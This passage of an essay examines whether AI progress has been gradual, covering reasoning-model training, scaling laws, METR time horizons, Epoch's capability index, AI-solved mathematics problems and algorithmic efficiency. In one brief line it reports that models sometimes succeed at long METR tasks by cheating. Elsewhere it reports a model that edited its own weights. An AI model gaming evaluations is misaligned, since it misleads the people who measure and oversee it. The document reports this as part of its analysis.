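Physical robots also have trouble using their existing skills in new conditions. According to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a robot can still encounter surprises after millions of practice steps, such as different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. Ying Wang and colleagues at New York University have developed a *world model* (a network that predicts what will follow from an action) that responds to such surprises during planning. This helps a robot carry out a plan but doesn't give it new kinds of action.

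Russell's test may be stricter than necessary. A baby learns to stand among people who already walk, and evolution has prepared its body and brain for standing. Few adults ever invent an action that has no name. A machine could reach human level with an inherited library of actions, as people do, so long as it can extend the library when necessary. By that standard, agents already do well at computer tasks. We still don't have robots that find useful actions without hints from people, so this item has been partly achieved.

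### Managing mental activity

Russell wanted a machine that could choose among many kinds of mental work, as Lee Sedol did and AlphaGo could not. Reasoning models do this by writing, since choosing the next words also means choosing what to work on next. Each token takes another pass through the network, and later tokens can draw on earlier ones, so the text serves as working memory. A model might restate a problem, try a small case, find a contradiction and start again.

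Models learn when to do each of these things by practicing on problems whose answers a program can check, not from rules that developers write. The model tries each problem several times. In a common method, the training program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. For example, if two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If the right attempts included a check of the arithmetic more often than the wrong ones did, checking becomes more common. If all eight attempts are right, every score is zero and the model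 learns nothing from the problem.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, using rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, with no examples of human reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and the model began to reconsider its earlier steps.

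Russell asked for systems that spend more effort on hard problems and stop when further thought isn't worth the time. Early reasoning models were often poor at stopping. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and elsewhere found that one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced thirteen solutions when asked for the sum of 2 and 3.

The way developers train reasoning models helps explain this. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of being right on an easy problem after 200 tokens, and another 2,000 tokens would raise that to 96 percent. If the reward depends only on being right, the model does better to continue. But if developers subtract 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens, the extra thinking lowers the reward by 0.02 and adds only 0.01 on average, so the model should stop. On a hard problem, the same 2,000 tokens might raise its chances from 30 to 50 percent, which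 far outweighs the penalty. A single small penalty can therefore encourage a model to think briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones. If the penalty is too large, however, the model stops too early on hard problems.

Models still misjudge how long to think. The model that edited its own weights in November 2026 had been failing some mathematics problems because it ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model found a direction in its internal calculations that separated its finished answers from its unfinished ones, and weakened that direction. Its score on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points, or about 32 more correct answers. Such a large gain from one edit suggests that training had left the model far from the best use of its time. It was a fairly small open model, though, and the largest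 commercial ones may do better.

Over longer periods, people still make many of the decisions about what deserves attention. OpenAI's research agents need someone to direct them, and Claude works under supervision. Schulman's remark about checking suggests that a model can't tell when a line of work is going badly. If so, it may spend days on something that an experienced researcher would drop in an afternoon.

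Reasoning models have partly acquired the fourth ability on Russell's list. They can organise varied mental work and combine the results, but they are less reliable at dividing up their time. Russell was sure that no design as simple as AlphaGo's could manage this, yet the method used to train reasoning models is not obviously more complicated. It consists of trying things, scoring them and repeating what worked.

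## Whether those abilities arrived gradually

Language models went from writing passable paragraphs in 2019 to proving famous conjectures in 2026. Whether this fast progress was gradual depends partly on the measure. As developers make a model larger, its prediction error may fall smoothly while its score on a particular test stays near zero and then rises sharply. Both curves show changes with model size. The pace of progress in years also depends on when developers build larger or better models, so measuring it requires a record of the best available model's performance over time.

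### Prediction error as models grow

Prediction error, the loss that training reduces, follows the smoothest path. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

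Here *N* is the number of weights (parameters) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 1 billion weights, the size term A/N^α is 406.4 divided by about 1,148, or 0.35. For 10 billion weights it is 0.16, and for 100 billion it is 0.07. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the term by a little over half, and the loss does not drop suddenly at any size.

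The formula also shows when a model was trained on too little text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.06 and the text term is 0.25, so adding text would have reduced the loss much more than adding weights. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion weights, was also trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best size for Gopher's training compute was about 40 billion weights. By their formula, a model of that size, trained on eight times as much text, would have had a loss of about 1.93 instead of 1.99.

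Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the fit by refitting the formula to 240 of the original data points. Their values differed significantly from the originals overall, though the differences in A, B and α were not significant individually. Their floor *E* is 1.82 and their β is 0.37. The two versions still agree closely on models of ordinary size, and both give a loss of 2.13 for 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens. They differ on how much further loss can fall at scales beyond the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the standard fitting method starts from a grid of trial values whose limits and spacing are set by rules of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless found that the original advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text holds up well. In all these versions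 of the law, loss falls smoothly as models and their training text grow.

This is weaker evidence for gradual progress than it may seem. A scaling law describes one design, trained in one way, so it can't rule out a new design with a much lower curve. Even if improvement is smooth with size, it can be abrupt in time when size increases quickly. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3, fifteen months later, had more than a hundred times as many. By the formula, that cut the size term from 0.31 to 0.06. Other companies released only a few models of intermediate size in between. Also, nobody can tell from a loss of 2.13 whether a model can add three-digit numbers.

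### Scores on particular tests

Scores on tests of particular skills improved much less smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that such an ability could not have been predicted directly by extending a scaling law from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks as examples. On tests like these, models below a certain size scored no better than chance, and larger ones scored far better.

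In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the leap might come from how the models were scored. They argued, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that all-or-nothing scores make abilities seem emergent, while continuous scores show the same models improving smoothly and predictably.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time (0.80²⁰).

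| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

If a model that was already good at individual steps became slightly better at them, someone who counted only finished tasks would see it go from useless to useful, and might conclude that it had acquired a new ability.

But the person who needs the task done usually cares about the last column. A tax return with 19 of its 20 lines correct is still wrong. If an accountant can find each wrong line in a minute, the model was already helpful at 0.80, with four lines to fix. If finding the mistakes takes as long as doing the return from scratch, the model is of little use until it gets nearly every line right, and then its usefulness jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone who measures the right thing can predict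 such a jump.

Their explanation also doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, at many points during training. They measured accuracy and two continuous scores: the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities. On all three measures, models made no progress until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. Perhaps a model spreads its probability evenly until it can compare the options, even as its grammar improves.

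The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. One kind that remains appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights. Some copies acquire the skill and others don't, with few in between. If one copy in ten succeeds at a small size, four in ten at a medium size and nine in ten at a large one, the average rises gradually even though each model either has the skill or lacks it.

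None of these curves plots performance against time. If a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 20 percent to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and 78. That rise looks steep on a chart of model sizes, but it takes four years. Halving the error rate also doubles the length of task that the model can finish half the time, for example from 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step to 138 at 99.5 percent.

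### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length indicates how hard a task is rather than how long the model takes, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

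METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones. In practice, success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

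In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158. At that rate horizons grow about sevenfold a year, or between five- and elevenfold given the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By May the best models were strong enough that METR warned its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

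Even the 12-hour figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calls it surprisingly high for so early in 2026, given the forecaster's earlier guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. But it doesn't take the number literally, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. Models also sometimes succeed by cheating. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours illegitimate.

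The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better people. If it did, the growth rate might still be biased, because the long tasks would be harder than their human times indicate.

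Equal gains in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024, so adjusting for difficulty would make progress in those years look slower and later progress more impressive.

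The series contains no large jump, but jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, so a steep trend makes large ones hard to achieve. A new model that took the horizon from 12 hours to 85, about two working weeks, would be only one year ahead of a sevenfold annual trend. One that took it to 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, would be two years ahead. To be ten years ahead, the threshold AI Impacts used for a moderate jump, a model would have to multiply the horizon by about 300 million. People could therefore experience a sudden and drastic change in what AI can do that counts as only a small jump when measured in years.

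METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they need little background, and a program can score them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human-level AI requires judgment too, so steady growth on checkable tasks is not enough to show how it will arrive.

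### Whether reasoning models caused a jump

Tracking general ability over a longer period requires many benchmarks, because models usually master any one within one to three years. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore combines benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best explain all the scores. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. On a standard S-shaped curve, it is 73 percent for a model one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make their difficulties comparable. On the scale Epoch uses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

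OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, and the non-reasoning line rises 6. On the release date, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, at 137.3 compared with 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

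The actual scores lead to a similar conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from June 2024, and o1-mini reached 136.6 less than three months later. That gain would normally have taken about a year, so o1-mini was about nine or ten months ahead of trend. Models without reasoning kept improving too, and GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini's score in February 2025.

The steeper slope has mattered more than the step. If the older line had continued for two more years, it would have reached about 145 in September 2026, about 20 points below the reasoning line. The step accounts for less than a quarter of that gap. Grace saw a similar pattern in the history of technology, where a jump often begins a period of faster progress. However, a nine-month step is far too small for AI Impacts to have counted it as even a moderate jump.

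There may have been no step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, including METR's horizons, the best predictions came from two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smooth curves that gradually steepen did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those puzzles and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for such conditions. The data covered only about a year before the reasoning models.

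The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

There are signs of another acceleration in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Extending the reasoning line to that month gives 168, with a 90 percent interval from about 164 to 174, so the record is at the very top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. But Epoch changed its statistical method at about the same time (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the new scores may not be quite comparable with the old line. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, also points out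 that no finite ability gives a perfect score on an S-shaped curve, so Epoch has to treat 100 percent as something slightly lower. Treating it as 99.9 percent instead of 99 places a model 50 percent further above the test's difficulty.

METR also found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025, for reasons it couldn't establish, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't judge the evidence well because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes. If the finding is right, it is another case of progress speeding up without a sudden jump.

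### Six months of mathematical results

Mathematics is the hardest field to reconcile with the view that AI progress has been gradual. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were solved, mostly by AI or by people who relied on it heavily. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

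At the average rate of those 34 years, 32 solutions would have taken longer than 34 years. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after they are proposed. At that rate, solving 32 problems out of 100 takes about 56 years. The two samples differ, and AI Impacts warned of biases in its own, but by either estimate the wave was a jump of decades' worth of progress, while the arrival of reasoning models was a jump of months' worth.

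The results came from more than one method. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The results also came over several months. In an interview with Epoch AI published by March 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what the best models could do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reported that by July AI had made important contributions of its own to research, for example on the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. At the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on whose main question no one had made progress for at least a decade. The 372 results followed in October, and the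 Riemann hypothesis in November.

Steady improvement could produce this pattern because the famous open problems are all harder than those the best mathematicians can readily solve, which they have already solved. Suppose that AI's mathematical ability rises by one point a month from zero, that the best mathematicians are at 50, and that 100 famous open problems are spread evenly in difficulty between 50 and 70. AI would solve none of them for the first 50 months, then five a month, or 30 in half a year, even though its ability kept rising at the same rate.

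Scores on a test that begins below that level should then rise more smoothly. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with checkable answers, is such a test. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 percent of the problems. In August 2025, Epoch recorded 19 percent for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's leading model. By September 2026, the best score was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts.

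The raw scores seem to take off, but percentages follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 100. The log-odds of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), correct for this. They rose from −3.9 to −1.5 in the first nine months and from −1.5 to 2.8 in the next thirteen, or 0.27 and 0.32 a month. The full GPT-5 did somewhat better than GPT-5 mini, and using its score would bring the two rates closer together. On this evidence, mathematical ability rose almost steadily for nearly two years before and during the wave. Three points are weak evidence of a trend, but extending the line through the first two would have given 89 percent for September 2026. A gradual trend can still surprise people who don't extend it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year.

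Epoch's index supports the same conclusion. It rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a gain that would have taken about ten months at the earlier rate. Progress in that half-year therefore looks about five months ahead of the earlier trend on a broad measure of ability, although it looks like a jump of decades if one counts famous problems.

Low cost made the wave of results larger. A mathematician can seriously attempt only a few great problems in a career, whereas OpenAI gave its model about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model got results on 372 problems, fully solving 63 percent of them and solving special cases of another 27 percent. So it fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it tried. The paper estimates the average cost of a result very roughly at between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same,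 the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI had spent under $2,000 on each of its ten August results, though Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Once a model can solve even a small share of open problems, its developers can run it on all of them within weeks and get decades' worth of results at once.

Even the most famous result had a weaker predecessor. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain solutions of an equation, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on the centre line of a strip one unit wide. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side, and Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined a proof of this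 without the full hypothesis. A different company proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later. Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first held here, but six weeks was very little warning.

The wave does support Bostrom's claim, taken from Yudkowsky, that the range from ordinary to brilliant people is narrow on a wider scale of ability. In mathematics, AI went from matching the best school students in July 2025 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Those sixteen months were much longer than the month Bostrom imagined, but a small fraction of the roughly thirty years that chess programs took to get from club level to Kasparov's.

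## How much of the progress came from scale and how much from new ideas

Developers kept changing their methods as they increased their budgets, so the growth of models doesn't show that scale caused most of the progress. Gradual progress doesn't show that new ideas were unimportant either, because many ideas arriving one after another also produce a smooth curve. Testing Necessity and Fewness means separating the contribution of scale from that of new ideas, then asking how many ideas contributed.

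### Estimating algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a 2024 model needed 600 units to reach a certain score and a 2025 model needs 100, efficiency has risen sixfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which they combined into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

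C = k ln F + b

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The value of *k* determines how much extra compute helps. To find it, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe but with different amounts of compute, so their scores show the effect of compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute, developers would have had to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

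Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) quote in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Because gains in compute and efficiency multiply, their shares of the total growth are proportional to their logarithms. These are ln 6 = 1.79 for efficiency and ln 4.1 = 1.41 for compute, so better methods account for 56 percent of the growth.

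The share of progress that came from better methods is very uncertain. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency are fourfold based on one Llama family, fivefold based on another and twentyfold based on the newest, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Better methods could therefore account for anything from none of the growth to nearly three quarters of it.

The estimate also includes improvements that didn't come from new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually treat algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute can't explain, much as economists measure productivity by the growth that labour and capital can't explain. If a laboratory pays experts to write ten thousand worked solutions and its next model scores higher for the same compute, the gain counts as algorithmic progress, even though nobody had a new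 idea about how to build AI.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it. Anthropic released some information in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

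GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ six years later requires compute to grow only 2.6-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of 4.1-fold. If efficiency still improves sixfold a year, the share of progress due to better methods rises to 65 percent. That share may be higher still, because overestimating a model's compute understates the contribution of its methods. But this comparison uses models from two different companies and leaves out the largest ones.

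Kaplan's article also shows how much developers gained without making their models better at predicting text. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same text-prediction loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The scores of OpenAI's models differed more. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the same loss, 0.904, for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, but scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

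Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore improved OpenAI's models more than a large increase in size did. OpenAI then scaled up the new method too, using about ten times as much compute for this training in o3 as in o1, and o3 scored 149. The new method came with a gain of 15.5 points, and more compute, perhaps with other refinements, added another 6.5. Anthropic didn't test all these models under the same settings, so small differences mean little.

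In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the prediction loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Improvement in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and the published figures don't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and better data.

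### The transformer

Before 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and summarizes everything so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates with each new token. By the thousandth token, information from the first has been through 999 updates, and much of it may be lost.

A transformer keeps its results for every token and can use any of them directly, through a calculation called *attention*. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far to get a score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the values.

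After the text "The dog that chased the cats", the next word should be "was", not "were". If "dog" gets a score of 3, "cats" 1 and the other four words 0, the network raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. This gives "dog" 75 percent of the weight, "cats" 10 percent and the other words 15 percent combined. The verb therefore agrees with "dog", although "cats" is closer. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries and keys, so nobody has to write a rule about verbs. Transformers also saved developers time because they can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

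Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the transformer design saves. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar size, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply. One likely reason is that larger models can use more distant information. A tiny network learns mostly which words tend to follow each other, and an LSTM's summary of the earlier text is good enough for that. A larger network could also learn to use a name or definition from several pages earlier, but an LSTM may have lost it by then. In 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell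 behind on later ones.

### A breakthrough without a jump

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the amounts of compute developers were using in 2017, the transformer needed about 77 times less compute for the same performance. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year takes about three years to grow 77-fold, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate jump. The change was also less sudden than a three-year jump, because researchers had been adding attention to LSTM-like translation systems since 2014. In its first published test, the transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by about 2 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations.

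The rest of the benefit came later. The saving relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year as compute grows along the usual trend, slightly more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. Developers gain more from the 2017 idea each time they train a larger model, without needing a further idea, and the result looks like steady progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose capability equals the quality of the algorithms or the available compute, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory has algorithms at 40 and compute at 100, and a new idea raises its algorithms to 1,000, its capability rises from 40 to 100. Any further gain requires more compute.

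However, an idea of this kind is likely to have a larger immediate effect the later researchers find it, if compute keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose nobody had thought of the transformer until 2026, and laboratories had gone on to train LSTMs with 10²⁶ operations. If the measured trend holds that far, switching to transformers would have improved models at once by as much as more than six years of growth in compute. This is a version of Bostrom's late insight, with unused compute in place of the other finished parts. Six years is still less than a moderate jump, though, and companies would probably not have spent so much on LSTMs.

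Such ideas can also be easy to overlook. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a method that saves 10 percent of the work in a small training run and 75 percent in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tried it only on small models might drop it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody would discover the value of such methods without a lot of compute.

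### Few large ideas or many small ones

To find out what the other improvements contributed, Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They tested:

- the simple function that each unit applies to its sum
- the way the network marks the order of words
- the step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range
- the schedule for the size of training steps
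- the rule that turns calculated directions into weight changes

None of these changes cut the compute needed by as much as half. Normalisation and the optimiser helped most, and the schedules made hardly any difference.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together produced a saving of only 7.9-fold. This weakens Hanson's case for thousands of small insights, because if many small improvements overlap, their combined effect is well below the product of their separate effects.

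Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to the compute of 2023, about 10²² operations for a typical notable model.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

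The better balance is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 advice to train smaller models on more text. That advice is hard to call a conceptual breakthrough, since it replaced one fitted formula with a better one. By this count, a single idea accounts for most of the progress in training efficiency over a decade, which is good evidence for Fewness.

An earlier estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold, so the table leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Even if small ideas account for all of that factor, the two large changes still account for 72 percent of the total gain. A bigger worry is that the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, so a slight error in the slope of the LSTM's curve becomes a large one when the curve is extended to 2023. Researchers also spent years learning to train large transformers well but never did the same for LSTMs,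 which might have done better with enough tuning. The study did not test the effect of better training data. In one comparison it cites, most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while a newer one was ten times more efficient.

Because the progress is concentrated in one idea, "sixfold a year" is harder to interpret. Many recent transformers use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only part of the network. These models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two, with no yearly improvement.

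This problem is smaller for recent years. Davidson thinks companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with methods from 2012. In his invented example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have needed 10²⁶ with the old methods, a saving of about 3.3-fold. The new methods would still save 2.5-fold at the previous year's compute, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra compute. Also, nearly all the models Ho and colleagues compared were transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't be the source of their sixfold rate.

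Something else must have driven progress after 2023, and it seems to have been less concentrated. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the obvious candidate, but Epoch AI estimated that it helped about as much as ten times the compute would, at a higher cost per answer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, together they grow about 25-fold, so a tenfold gain equals less than nine months of growth. That fits the size of the step in Epoch's index when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI also cautions that several things changed within a few months, as developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and gave them more compute to answer with.

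Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of mathematical problem solving also found that algorithms improved mostly in small steps, which added up to fairly smooth progress. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that she considered her figures optimistic, since people tend to measure the problems on which progress is fast.

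### How three ideas spread

The transformer, training on human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning are the strongest candidates for breakthroughs since 2017. Each had precursors.

| Idea | Earlier work | Key paper or system | Early use by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention in translation, 2014 | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 |
| Training on human feedback | Agents trained by human scores, 2008 | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017; OpenAI's InstructGPT, early 2022 | Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 |
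| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Models trained on their own correct solutions, 2022 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 |

The transformer paper and the main early paper on human feedback both appeared on June 12, 2017. The human feedback paper, led by Christiano, described a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. A person compared pairs of short clips about 900 times, choosing the better one each time. Another network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The person didn't have to define a backflip, which partly answers Russell's objection about the robot that learns to stand up.

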